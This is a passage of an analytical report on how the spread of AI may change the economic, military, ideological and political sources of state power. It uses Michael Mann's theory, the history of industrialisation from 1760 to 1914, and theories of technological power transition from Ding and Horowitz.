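# How the spread of advanced AI changes the economic, military, ideological and political sources of state power

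## The four sources of state power and the ways AI spreads

State power is the capacity of a government and its agencies to get people, firms and other states to do things they would otherwise not do. Governments use it when they collect taxes, conscript soldiers, run schools or close a border. These acts draw on resources from the wider society: goods to tax, people who will fight, beliefs that make an order seem rightful, and officials who can reach every district. A new technology can change any of these resources. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that writes, classifies, plans and increasingly acts without supervision, is spreading through workplaces, armies, media and ministries at once. Which of the state's resources does it alter first, and do states direct the change or adapt to it afterwards?

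Explaining how AI changes state power requires a way to sort the resources that states draw on. The scheme that historical sociologists debate most comes from the sociologist Michael Mann, who wrote a four-volume history of power from prehistory to 2011.

### What a state is, and two ways for it to be strong

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) adapts Max Weber's definition of the state. In Mann's version, a state is a distinct set of institutions and staff, with political relations radiating outwards from its centre to cover a territory with definite borders, within which it has a monopoly of binding rule-making. Weber's version also gives the state a monopoly of physical violence. Mann omits this because it tends to equate the state with military force, and he thinks the two are different, though his critics disagree.

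A state can be powerful in two senses. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Mann illustrates it with a "Red Queen" who can shout "off with his head" and have it done, provided the person is at hand. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A government that deducts income tax from wages before workers are paid has a great deal of it. According to Mann, no state, however absolute its monarch, could do this before about 1850.

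The two vary independently, so they give four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: ancient Rome | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany |

A medieval king governed mostly through magnates, clergy and towns, who supplied the infrastructure on their own terms. Mann guesses that even the strongest state of the twelfth century absorbed less than 2% of national product. The Roman emperor had his own agents and could in principle order anything, outside a few matters nominally left to the Senate. But an ancient army could march only 60 to 75 miles without fresh supplies, perhaps nearly 100 under Alexander and the Romans, so emperors had to bargain with local notables to get anything done at a distance.

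In a capitalist democracy, by contrast, officials can find almost anyone within a day, but they cannot overturn property law or kill their opponents. Voters, financiers and courts largely set the goals that the bureaucracy enforces. In an authoritarian state, rival groups can neither escape the state's reach nor organise outside it, so they fight for control of it from within. These are ideal types, and Mann adds that despotism probably reduced the reach of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union somewhat, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did.

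Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, with a great jump in industrial societies, while despotic power has risen and fallen in every era without any trend. A state with more reach makes more binding rules, and Mann thinks this makes despotic treatment of individuals and marginal minorities more likely, even where the state stays weak against dominant groups. If AI software helps a tax office find undeclared income, infrastructural power has risen, but it takes separate evidence to show that the government can now ignore parliament, employers or unions.

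### Four sources and two distinctions

The larger theory, set out in *The Sources of Social Power* (Mann, 1986), starts from the claim that society is not a single, bounded unit. People form networks around four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political (the "IEMP model"). The boundaries of these networks rarely coincide. For example, a church, a market, an army's striking range and a tax district cover different areas.

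In the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann derives ideological power from the human need for ultimate meaning, shared norms and ritual. A family that fasts for religious reasons is responding to this power. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume the products of nature, and an employer who sets the week's shifts has a little of it.

Mann first defined military power as organised physical force in the form of "concentrated coercion", but an employer who threatens to sack someone also coerces. He later redefined it as the social organisation of concentrated lethal violence, which covers a street gang collecting protection money as well as an army. Political power is the centralised regulation of life within a territory, for example through a speed limit that changes at the border.

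Two further distinctions apply to all four sources. The first, which Mann took from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, is between distributive power, which some people hold over others, and collective power, which people gain together over nature or third parties. The encyclopedia entry *Collective and distributive power* gives Parsons's test: power is distributive if the total is fixed, so that one party's gain must be another's loss. Most relations involve both kinds. Workers and employers, for example, quarrel over wages, but both need the factory to run. Mann's large-scale example of collective power is the twentieth century's gain in farm and factory output, which let world population grow from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010. A technology can produce such a gain without much changing the ranking of classes or states, or it can change the ranking without producing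 a collective gain.

The second distinction is between authoritative and diffused power. Authoritative power works by command and conscious obedience, as when a sergeant orders a platoon to move. Diffused power spreads without anyone giving an order. When the price of bread rises, thousands of households change what they eat, and most of them experience the pressure as impersonal, almost as a fact of nature. Armies and states rely more on authoritative power, while markets and ideologies rely more on diffused power.

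### A state without tools of its own

In his 1984 essay, Mann argues that all social groups use military, economic and ideological techniques of power. The state uses the same three, "adding no fourth means peculiar to itself". So although political power is one of the four sources, Mann does not treat it as a separate instrument that only states hold.

The state has a distinctive form of organisation, in which authority runs outwards from a centre and stops at a border. In Mann's comparison, General Motors controls the assembly of cars, not the territory around Detroit, and tries to extend that function wherever there is demand. Religions also spread across borders. Only states, in principle, regulate everything inside one bounded area. Other groups need some of that regulation, for instance to enforce contracts or defend a coast, but cannot supply it themselves because they are not organised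 territorially. They therefore hand resources to a state elite and cannot fully recover them afterwards.

Mann turns this into two hypotheses, which he summarizes as "First function, then exploitation." The first is that infrastructural power comes from the usefulness, at a given time and place, of central coordination that groups in society cannot provide for themselves. The second is that despotic power comes from those groups' inability to control the central apparatus once it exists.

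No technique therefore belongs to the state by nature. Mann finds that methods of record-keeping, communication and surveillance spread beyond the organisation that invented them, sometimes from states into society, as in his extended example of writing, and sometimes from society to states. On this account, both governments and companies will use AI. The useful questions are whether AI makes central coordination over a territory more valuable, and whether it makes people outside the state more or less able to control the officials who do the coordinating.

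### Objections to the scheme

Perry Anderson, a Marxist historian, complained that the state has no distinctive power, only a mixture of force and belief. Mann himself had written something close to this in 1984. In a preface added to the first volume in 2012, he answers that the same could be said of landlords and capitalists, whose hold over peasants and workers also rests on force and belief. If ownership makes economic power a separate category, then sovereignty, which amounts to legal ownership of the regulation of a territory, does the same for political power. He grants that states arose from particular combinations of the other three sources, but argues that once they existed they had effects of their own, above all "caging" social life inside national borders.

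The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi raised a related objection, that political and military power should not be separated because physical force stands behind every law. Mann replies that most states seldom use lethal force at home and escalate to it in steps, from riot police to shows of strength to troops who shoot to kill. He also points to organised violence that no state runs, such as that of the British East India Company's private army, feudal levies, guerrillas and criminal gangs. Armies can also strike far beyond the area a government can administer. Two years after the Falklands War, Mann wrote that Britain could defeat Argentina there but could not give the islands a political future.

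The reply works for gangs, guerrillas and expeditions, but it is weaker for a modern state with firm control of its army. In a preface to the second volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann (1993) concedes that in the advanced countries between 1760 and 1914, only the separateness of the officer caste kept military power autonomous from political power. For AI, then, the line between military and political power will be easiest to see where armed groups or private contractors obtain the technology, and hardest to see inside a defence ministry.

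Mann concedes more on ideology. He accepts that critics including Joseph Bryant and Philip Gorski have a point when they say he treats religion too rationally and too briefly. He withdrew an earlier claim that religion has declined worldwide since the nineteenth century, and he admits that his second volume neglects racism, a major ideology of its period. He still defends his uneven coverage, arguing that ideological power is erratic: it mostly reproduces existing arrangements but occasionally breaks through them, as in the early spread of Christianity. Ralph Schroeder defends him more firmly in *An Anatomy of Power*, a collection of essays on Mann. Schroeder argues that ideas have no effect unless a network or organisation carries them, so historians should identify the carriers before crediting a doctrine with an effect. The same test is worth applying to claims that chatbots change what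 populations believe.

In the collection *Global Powers*, Schroeder objects that Mann's list of sources omits science and technology. Mann's answer in the third volume is that science has hugely increased collective power but has very little distributive power, because scientists put their work at the service of people who hold other kinds of power. For example, governments and generals made the decisions about the bomb that nuclear physicists built. Whether this holds for AI depends on whether its makers keep serving such people. Suppose a company can bargain with a ministry because it alone has a capable system. Mann could still classify this as economic power, since the company owns a scarce means of production, though this would obscure the fact that the scarce thing is knowledge.

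Mann set out to learn whether one source of power ultimately determines the others. Schroeder judges that Mann's history instead ends up with a chain of causes, in which military pressure strengthens a state, the state promotes growth, and growth extends the state's reach. That chain may describe events accurately, but it doesn't explain which source is primary. Mann rejects any simple hierarchy. The closest he comes is to say that economic and military power shaped Western societies most until 1815, and that economic and political power did so by the end of the nineteenth century. He calls even this a heroic simplification that makes him uneasy. He is more confident that economic and political power work steadily, while military and ideological power stay in the background for long periods and then erupt. Investigators can use the scheme to decide where to look and to avoid stopping at one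 source, but they need dated evidence to establish which source a new technology changes first, because the scheme doesn't predict it.

### Two other lists

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, divided the sources of power differently, into security, production, finance and knowledge. Whoever controls one of these four structures has what she called structural power. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, explains this as the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others operate, rather than to influence particular decisions directly. In AI, structural power includes control of investment, supply chains, technical standards and cloud platforms, as well as ownership of the models. A country may use AI widely without controlling any of these.

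Strange's list is clearer than Mann's on two points. It separates finance from production, whereas Mann puts both under economic power. This distinction matters because the people who fund a data centre and the people who make its chips may live in different countries and want different things. Strange also treats knowledge as something its holders can withhold, which Mann's account of science leaves out. But her list has no obvious place for belief and loyalty, which is a large omission when analysing a state that needs its citizens to accept its right to rule.

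The most recent of the three lists, from *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), was written with AI in mind. It has five "modalities" of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. This list separates epistemic from narrative power, while Mann has a single ideological source. The distinction is useful because a ranking algorithm that determines which documents a reader finds has power over what that reader can know, without relying on any creed or ritual.

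They also propose, more boldly, that some AI systems now count as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They define an actor by its function, without assuming consciousness, as something whose operations others must arrange their behaviour around, whose outputs they must treat as decisions, and which they cannot easily bypass. When fraud-detection software flags a customer and the bank freezes the account, they say, the bank is responding to another actor.

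In Mann's scheme, the same scene would be a bank using a technique. For now that description seems safer, because the bank chose the software and can replace it, and the customer will sue the bank. But the description would fail, as *The Digital Gorilla* points out, if nobody in the organisation could any longer override the system without intolerable consequences. Mann's list does not cover that case, because all his power-holders are people in organisations.

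### Five channels, and who can close them

Mann's point about leaking techniques does not explain how they leak. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its makers to other users, organisations and countries, can follow several routes, some much easier to block than others. Five of them matter for AI. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer sets during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model.

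Most people encounter advanced AI through paid access to hosted models. The weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet through an app or their own software. The developer can therefore close an account, exclude a country or retire a model at will, and a cloud company that rents out the machines can also stop the service. A government with jurisdiction over either firm can order it to do so, and the customer's own government can block the connection. Customers can sometimes get around these barriers by using resellers or false identities, but a business or public service built on hosted access still depends on the continued permission of these firms and governments.

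With open-weight models, by contrast, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and usually modify them. The developer can decline to publish the next version, and licence terms may give it grounds to sue, but it cannot shut off or recall copies that others have already downloaded. A government can forbid the models' use on its territory, but enforcing the ban depends on the state's infrastructural power, since officials would have to find the copies. Because large models need a lot of compute, whoever supplies the chips can still indirectly limit how widely and how fast a user runs them.

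Chips and data centres are heavy, expensive and visible, and they cross borders through ports, so this channel best suits the way a state is organised. The firms that design and manufacture advanced chips can refuse to sell them, and governments can refuse to license their export, as the United States has done since 2022. Before delivery, the exporting side holds the power. Afterwards, the chips go on working until they fail or become uncompetitive, and the seller can withhold only spare parts, software support and the next generation of chips. Where a foreign company builds and runs a data centre in a host country, the company can shut down the machines from abroad and the host government can cut the electricity or seize the building, but neither side gets a working service by doing so.

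Know-how spreads through published papers, engineers who change employers, and theft. It also spreads through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, copying some of its abilities without seeing its weights. Nobody can prevent this spread completely, but companies can stop publishing, watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, and guard their offices and servers. Governments can refuse visas, restrict their own specialists' travel, and prosecute thieves. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, which may matter a good deal in a race. But simply knowing that a method works helps rivals, and that knowledge gets out almost at once.

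In state procurement, a ministry buys an AI system for its tax office, hospitals or army, or pays a firm to build one. The ministry can cancel the contract, a legislature can refuse the money, and a court may rule a particular use unlawful. The supplier can also withdraw or set conditions on use, and if it is a foreign company, its home government can influence the deal. Of the five channels, procurement affects infrastructural power most directly, because the buyer is the apparatus that carries out the state's decisions.

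It is also the channel where the gap between the formal right to stop using a system and the practical ability to stop grows widest. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how organisations redesign their procedures around a system's outputs, train staff to work with it, and buy further software that depends on it. After some years, a minister can still cancel the contract, but staff may no longer know how to do the work without the system. If it runs on a foreign company's servers, people in another country can also switch it off at short notice.

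## How states absorbed industrial technology, 1760 to 1914

Governments have often depended on techniques that others invented, and they have lost control of several they invented themselves. Mann's main example is writing. It began inside the Mesopotamian state, at the storehouses of city temples, where scribes drew simple signs to record who owned what and what they owed the community. The signs later developed into cuneiform, a simpler, syllabic script, but literacy stayed within the bureaucracy. In the third and second millennia BC, the Akkadian Empire and its successors relied on it to stabilise their courts and communications. At that stage writing supported despotic rule, apparently in some alliance with property owners.

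By about 1000 BC, when alphabetic script and parchment were becoming common, the bureaucracies had lost their lead. The main pioneers were now peasant traders, village priests and trading peoples such as the Arameans, Phoenicians and Greeks, who lived in loose federations of small states. Their power came to rival that of the empires. Mann thinks that before modern communications, states could not stop their resources and techniques from passing into private hands. Ancient rulers could not supervise distant agents, who over time turned land grants, the profits of office and state techniques such as literacy and coinage into private property.

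There is less evidence for this story than its neatness suggests. Carugati and Benati, in *Writing and the Early State*, call the invention of writing "surprisingly ill understood" and note that little formal work has tested the many theories linking it to the rise of states. The Phoenicians may have prospered for reasons that had little to do with their alphabet.

Techniques have also moved from companies to states. During industrialisation, Western firms developed new systems of accounting, surveillance and communication, with their governments as junior partners, and the Soviet state later ran similar systems on a far larger scale. Mann's evidence is the resemblance between these systems, and he does not trace who copied what from whom. He also leaves open whether an industrial state can keep the techniques it acquires, which Akkad and Rome could not do. Perhaps it can, because the Soviet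 government could control its provincial officials in a way that no earlier state could.

### What states spent, and on what

In *The rise of the modern state*, a group of four chapters in his second volume, Mann (2012) distinguishes four kinds of state growth during industrialization: in size, in the scope of functions, in bureaucracy and in political representation. He follows them through the finances and staffing of Austria, Britain, France, Prussia (later Germany) and the United States, and finds that they did not move together. He offers this account in place of the German economist Adolf Wagner's 1863 "law" of ever-growing state activity, which still influences people who study public budgets.

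Western states first grew in size, almost entirely because of war. Schroeder's introduction to *An Anatomy of Power* reports Mann's finding that the taxes and men devoted to war peaked in 1815, at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, and that these states were then at their largest relative to the rest of society. Over the following century they took on more kinds of work but shrank in relative terms. Mann was surprised to find, as he writes in his preface to the volume, that by 1914 their finances were no larger a share of the economy than at the start of the period, because the economy had grown slightly faster than the state.

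How states spent the money changed much more. According to the chapter of *The rise of the modern state* on military power, war was the main business of states in 1760, and the armed forces still took half of their resources in 1910. Most of the change in non-military spending came after about 1870, when, Mann writes in the last of the four chapters, all these states massively extended roads, canals, railways, the post, the telegraph and mass schooling. Some also took direct ownership of railways or productive industries, and shortly before 1914 they began to widen poor relief into more general welfare programmes. People whose great-grandparents had dealt with the state mainly through tax collectors and recruiting sergeants could not, in Mann's words, return to "their normal historical practice of ignoring the state".

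A separate series gives an idea of the amounts. The IEA (2017), a British free-market think tank, published a table of general government spending as a percentage of national output, using estimates by the economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht together with OECD data:

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 9.4 | 12.7 | 26.2 |
| Germany | 10.0 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| France | 12.6 | 17.0 | 27.6 |
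| United States | 7.3 | 7.5 | 12.1 |

Between 1870 and 1913, governments' share of the economy rose by about a third in Britain and by almost half in Germany. This probably doesn't contradict Mann, because if states had been shrinking relative to the economy since 1815, a series that begins in 1870 begins near the bottom. The American figures are more informative, because the United States industrialised enormously in those 43 years and its governments' share hardly moved. In all four countries, the share rose more between 1913 and 1920, a period that included the First World War, than it had in the previous 43 years. Industry gave governments much more to tax, but they taxed it on that scale only because of the war.

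Some historians of eighteenth-century Britain dispute Mann's starting point. They argue that Britain spent a markedly smaller share of its revenue on war than its European rivals, that its government already invested heavily in colonial development, and that war did not make the British state. If they are right, the shift toward civilian spending after 1870 was less of a break in Britain than Mann suggests. His broader point about timing still largely holds, because no state could have budgeted for railways, telegraphs or mass schooling in 1760.

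### More power together, and a similar ranking

Mann distinguishes collective power, which people gain together, from distributive power, which some hold over others. His central claim about industry is that capitalism enormously accelerated the growth of collective power, mostly through the diffuse pressure of markets (*Theoretical conclusions*, a later chapter of the same volume). A second spurt of industrial growth, beginning in the 1880s, improved the material conditions of every class and both sexes. It lifted people in the West above bare subsistence and nearly doubled the human life span.

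Mann thinks distributive power changed much less. In Schroeder's account, this is because industrial capitalism consists mainly of diffused power, so it did not fundamentally reorganise the relations of command between groups, including classes. The state elite did not gain much independence either. In his 1984 essay, Mann judges that Western governments, despite their new reach, had not curbed their main rival, the capitalist class. International banks and corporations still held them to much the same rules of capitalist rationality as a century earlier.

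Dowd (1971), in *The State, Power and the Industrial Revolution, 1750–1914*, a paper for the Union for Radical Political Economics, doubts that an agrarian or commercial society can industrialise without a change in its power relations. His evidence includes the British manufacturers who forced their way into a Parliament of landowners. This conflicts with Mann's view less than it seems to, because Dowd describes one group of property owners gaining ground on another, while Mann asks whether owners as a whole lost their hold on workers, or whether states became less dependent on owners.

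A more serious limit on the claim that industry left distributive power (the power some people hold over others) mostly unchanged is that it applies only to relations within the leading Western countries. Mann's second volume deliberately leaves out the European empires, and he describes the long nineteenth century as the first period in which one regional civilisation dominated all four sources of power across the world. For people in India or West Africa, distributive power changed a great deal.

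The third part of the argument is that nation-states adapted industry to their own ends. Steam engines, factories and railways spread easily across borders and brought similar changes wherever they went. But states already existed when these technologies arrived, so capitalism developed in territorial segments, each largely bounded by a state and its overseas sphere of influence, with its own currency, tariffs and property law. Even a firm that traded across Europe had to enforce its contracts in a particular state's courts.

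The effect is clearest in labour conflict, which had similar economic causes everywhere but different outcomes. Workers in every industrial country resented their employers but depended on them for a living. Mann argues that the outcome depended on how far each state let workers share political power. The more a state excluded them, the more likely they were to organise as a class and to find revolution plausible. By his reckoning, class and revolutionary feeling was strongest in Russia, followed by Austria-Hungary and Germany, then France and Britain, and weakest in the United States. The comparison covers only six countries, which differed in many ways besides voting rights. Still, if factory technology alone had determined working-class politics, we would not expect Russia to rank first, since it had fewer factories than Britain.

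In *States, Ancient and Modern*, Mann (1977) argued that states had substantial autonomy until industrial capitalism arrived and a negligible amount afterwards, so that for most purposes a modern state could be reduced to its class structure. He reasoned that ancient empires covered more ground than any economy of their time, whereas modern economies extend beyond any state, and he pointed to a British government that had to clear its decisions with the International Monetary Fund. By his second volume, he was arguing that the advanced world had become more centred on states during the nineteenth century. The two positions are partly compatible, because a government can organise much more of national life while having little freedom to defy investors. But anyone who cites Mann to show that states mastered industry should know that he once drew nearly the opposite conclusion from much of the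 same history.

### An explanation without a clear cause

Schroeder admires this account but complains that it doesn't identify what drove the transformation. He finds three possible explanations in it. The first is that the transformation was a very long process, which in England began well before the factories. The second is that the two industrial revolutions were the decisive breaks, in which case science and technology, which lie outside Mann's four sources, would have to explain the change. The third, which Schroeder thinks is closest to Mann's own view, is that war strengthened the state, the stronger state promoted growth, and growth extended the state's reach.

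Whether states directed industrial technology depends partly on which explanation is right. If science and technology were the driving force, governments were responding, however skilfully, to a change that began elsewhere. If the chain is right, they had helped to cause that change by building tax offices and navies that later proved useful for commerce. The dates fit the chain fairly well, since relative state size peaked in 1815, before the railways, and civilian functions multiplied after 1870. But the dates would also fit an account in which war came before invention without causing it. Testing between the two would require a country that had only one of the wars and the growth, and none of Mann's five cases meets that condition.

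### Britain and the countries that came later

Britain is the usual example of a country that industrialised without state direction. The economic historian W. O. Henderson, whom Dowd quotes, thought the British government was inactive because it "saw no good reason why it should do anything". Until about 1975, according to The New York Review of Books, historians also tended to describe the eighteenth-century English state as small, weak and decentralised, with a tiny bureaucracy, a few great families at the centre and amateur gentry running the counties.

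Dowd replies that it takes a powerful state to create a free market. Older arrangements gave millions of people some protection, and the government had to remove them against opposition. Parliament dismantled Elizabethan labour legislation, banned workers' associations through the Combination Laws, and provided the legal means for enclosure, which drove small cultivators off the land. Courts hanged people for property crimes. At Peterloo, in Manchester, cavalry charged a crowd demanding parliamentary reform. Anyone who measures the state's role only by industrial policies such as subsidies and tariffs will miss these actions.

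Some of the British state's influence on industry was accidental. Politically connected wool manufacturers persuaded Parliament to keep out Indian calicoes, a light printed cotton cloth. This protected wool for a while, but it also gave British cotton manufacturers an opening. By the early nineteenth century they were overtaking wool in exports and profits, and cotton became the leading industry of the age.

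Later industrialisers acted more deliberately. The classic account is Alexander Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). British factories had started small, and their owners could expand out of profits and short-term credit. A country that began two generations later had to buy large, expensive plant from the outset, usually with little capital of its own, so some institution had to raise the money. The big banks did this in Germany. Russia's banks were too weak, so the treasury raised it by taxing a poor peasantry. Gerschenkron argued that the more backward a country was at the start, the more it relied on such central direction.

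Mann uses industrial catch-up as one of his main examples of how states gain infrastructural power. He sees a cumulative pattern in France, Prussia, Japan and Russia, each more centralised than the last, with state finance and state enterprises protected by tariffs. He adds that an urgent economic need does not in itself strengthen a state, because merchants or landowners might meet it. But central coordination is often useful to a country trying to catch up with a rival.

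The pattern has exceptions. Germany is the standard example of a strong state directing industrialisation, but much of its industrial capital came from private banks. The United States also industrialised after Britain and behind high tariffs, yet its governments still spent only 7.5% of national output in 1913. A late start seems to lead governments to protect national industry more reliably than to fund it. Dowd warns that the familiar picture of a weak British state, a meddling French one and a powerful German one creates as much confusion as enlightenment.

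### Taxes, soldiers and bargaining

The American sociologist Charles Tilly gives the best-known explanation of why governments did not simply use their growing reach against their own people. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* compares early European rulers to racketeers who charge for protection against dangers that they partly create themselves. To fight rivals, a ruler must extract money, food and men from a population that would rather keep them. Extraction requires collectors, records and courts, which outlast the war. It also provokes resistance. Where people resisted strongly enough, rulers found it worthwhile to make concessions, such as guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which then limited what the next ruler could do.

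Changes in warfare also favoured territorial states. In Mann's account, armies that could coordinate infantry, cavalry and artillery gradually displaced feudal levies of knights and retainers from the thirteenth century onwards. These armies needed regular supplies of men and money, which eventually only territorial states could provide, so grand duchies, prince-bishops and leagues of towns lost out.

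Rulers bargained with the people who held what they needed, and for a long time those people were a minority. Dowd estimates that in the early nineteenth century about 70% of the British population, including soldiers and seamen, had no representation in Parliament, even indirectly. Britain could hire men or press them into service, so it beat Napoleon while conceding almost nothing to those who fought. The taxpayers and lenders who financed the war were well represented. Prussia fought often and stayed autocratic. Max Weber thought its rulers managed this by relying on the Junkers, a declining class of landlords, while the middle and working classes were still too politically timid to take their place.

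Mann accepts Tilly's formula, that war made the state and the state made war, only for Europe and only up to the middle of the nineteenth century. He cites Miguel Centeno's finding that Latin American states seldom fought wars and remained weak, and Jeffrey Herbst's similar conclusion about Africa after colonial rule. These findings support the link between war and state-building only negatively, by showing what happened where wars were rare. In Europe, later bargaining between states and citizens increasingly concerned schools, transport and poverty relief. Tilly, in a later book, traced the growth of social services to bargains over the state's protection of its citizens.

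Near the end of his essay, Tilly discusses the reverse case, countries whose armies received their weapons and training from foreign powers. Their rulers had less need to raise resources at home, so they never had to make the concessions European rulers made, and their officers became unusually powerful compared with everyone else. So European rulers were restrained by their dependence on particular people for particular things. Industry raised the value of what those people could give or withhold, but it did not create the dependence.

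### Four tests of state mediation

State mediation means that a state shapes who gets a technology, on what terms and for what purposes, so that the technology's effects pass through state institutions. Mann, Dowd and Tilly all describe parts of this, but none lists criteria for recognising it. This report builds the four questions below from their work.

States differed in whether they built or ran the networks through which industrial technology worked. After 1870 every state in Mann's study extended its railways, posts and telegraphs, but private companies built the British railways under Acts of Parliament, whereas Prussia bought up most of its lines from 1879. Licensing and regulation gave a state some control over a network, but ownership gave it more, because an owner can decide where the track goes.

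Tariffs, state finance and a protected home market are evidence that a state used a technology that crossed borders for national ends, and there is plenty of it among the late industrialisers. A state has not done this where foreign lenders or suppliers set the terms, as Mann thought they did for Britain in the 1970s.

Mann gives the Soviet systems of accounting and surveillance as an example of a state taking over techniques that firms had developed. A state that only buys a firm's product absorbs less than one that learns to do the work itself, because it must go back to the seller whenever something changes.

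Industrialization caused conflicts that people could settle inside or outside the state's institutions. Mann argues that every dispute a state routinely regulates ties the parties more closely to its territory and loosens their ties to both smaller localities and cross-border movements. Suppression by force, such as a cavalry charge, does not count as a settlement, and neither does a bargain that employers and unions strike without the government's involvement. The British Reform Act of 1832 brought one conflict into Parliament. By 1831, 16% of the population lived in cities of more than 100,000 people, but landowners still dominated Parliament and the new towns had very little representation. Manufacturers who wanted cheaper food and an end to old trading monopolies could petition Parliament, but few could sit in it. Although the Act changed nothing directly for most workers, it let more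 manufacturers into Parliament, where they continued their dispute with landowners.

The four answers can easily differ for the same state. Britain before 1870 did poorly at building networks but well at containing conflict, at least among the propertied. Even four clear yeses would not prove that rulers had become freer to ignore their subjects. By 1914 the answer to most of the questions was yes for most Western states, yet the capitalist class and, increasingly, voters still constrained them. The answers also depend on which government is being assessed. The railways and telegraphs of British India would score highly for the government in London, but Indians had little say over where the lines went or whom they served.

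## Theories of which states gain from new technology, and how fast

As they industrialised in the nineteenth century, Western states all extended their reach within their own borders, but some gained far more power relative to their rivals than others did. Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands, and by 1914 the United States had overtaken Britain. Scholars of international relations call a change of leader among the great powers a power transition. They disagree about the causes, and their explanations lead to different forecasts for AI.

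### Monopoly in a new industry

The oldest of these explanations concerns leading sectors, the few new industries that grow fastest in a given era. A breakthrough creates such an industry, and firms in one country enter it first. For some years they have no foreign competitors, so they can charge far more than their costs. They spend some of the profits on research, which prolongs their lead, and the government can tax the profits to fund its military. The advantage ends when rivals learn to make the same thing. The usual examples are cotton textiles in Britain and chemicals in Germany. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding described this as the standard explanation of how technology reorders the great powers in his Oxford thesis (2021), then argued against it.

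On this view, the country that gains most from AI is the one whose firms sell the best models and chips to everyone else. Economic power shifts first, through the profits of a few companies, and how well ordinary hospitals and factories use AI matters less. Governments that restrict chip exports reason similarly, treating some goods as too strategic to share. The theory would look wrong if one country kept its monopoly for a decade while its economy as a whole fell behind a rival's. It would not apply if rivals copied each new model too quickly for anyone to earn monopoly profits.

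### The costs of adopting a military innovation

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, tried to explain in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) why only some armed forces adopt a rival's innovation, even though they usually hear about it fairly soon. According to his adoption-capacity theory, adoption depends on how much money and organisational change the innovation requires. The money required depends on the price of the equipment and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational change depends on how far a force must alter its training, career paths and idea of how to fight. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, and very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet armed groups that had fought in other ways for decades were slow to take it up.

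*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021), a study of how electricity changed warfare, describes how the need to reorganise can delay adoption. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Radio let an office on land send orders to captains who had previously been in sole command at sea. Money limits how many states can adopt an innovation, while the need to reorganise can hold back a rich, established force and help a newcomer with fewer old practices to change.

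Horowitz applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). If commercial firms keep leading the field and military algorithms closely resemble civilian ones, AI should spread quickly among armed forces. First movers would struggle to keep their advantage, and military gaps between countries, including the United States and China, could narrow. He added that this would not happen if the most important military uses came out of purely military research, or if the cost of compute shut out all but the wealthiest states.

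On this theory, military power can therefore shift early, starting with uses that are cheap and fit existing units, such as software that sorts drone footage for analysts who already do this. Uses that threaten someone's command should come later. Horowitz's theory would be weakened if poor and rigid armed forces took up expensive, disruptive systems as readily as rich and flexible ones. The forecast of a narrowing gap could fail independently, if the strongest militaries pulled further ahead even though the technology remained commercial.

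### Skills and the spread of general-purpose technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a book that grew out of his thesis, Ding argues that the state that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains the most, whoever invented it. Economists define such a technology as one that keeps improving, has many uses in many industries, and yields its full benefits only when other things change to suit it. Ding and Dafoe illustrate the last of these properties with the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered plant, one central engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who just replaced the engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The main gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the plant around this change.

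Every industry needs people who can do this kind of redesign, and Ding thinks the supply of them is the bottleneck. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview about the book, he attributes Britain's rise to the spread of iron machine-making and mechanisation through the whole economy. This was slower than the growth of cotton, the country's fastest-growing industry, which a leading-sector theorist would credit instead. In his view, Britain's large supply of mechanics and machinists, who could put the new iron machines to work in many trades, mattered more than James Watt's inventiveness. He makes a similar argument about the United States before 1914. Germany had the more advanced chemical industry, but universities across the United States trained practical mechanical engineers, who introduced interchangeable parts into the manufacture of sewing machines, bicycles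 and many other products.

Britain also had cheap coal and the strongest navy in the world, so the British case alone can't show that skills were the cause. Japan is a better test because the two theories predict opposite outcomes there. In the 1980s Japanese firms took large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. But Japan's productivity stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that this happened because Japan adopted computers less widely than the United States did, having concentrated software engineering training in a few elite centres.

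*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, offers other explanations. The reviewer David Kang thinks Japan was too small, with about a third of the American population. The true ratio was nearer a half, but his objection still holds, because Japan would have needed twice the American income per head to match America's total income. He also blames a complacent political system that avoided reform, and notes that Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019.

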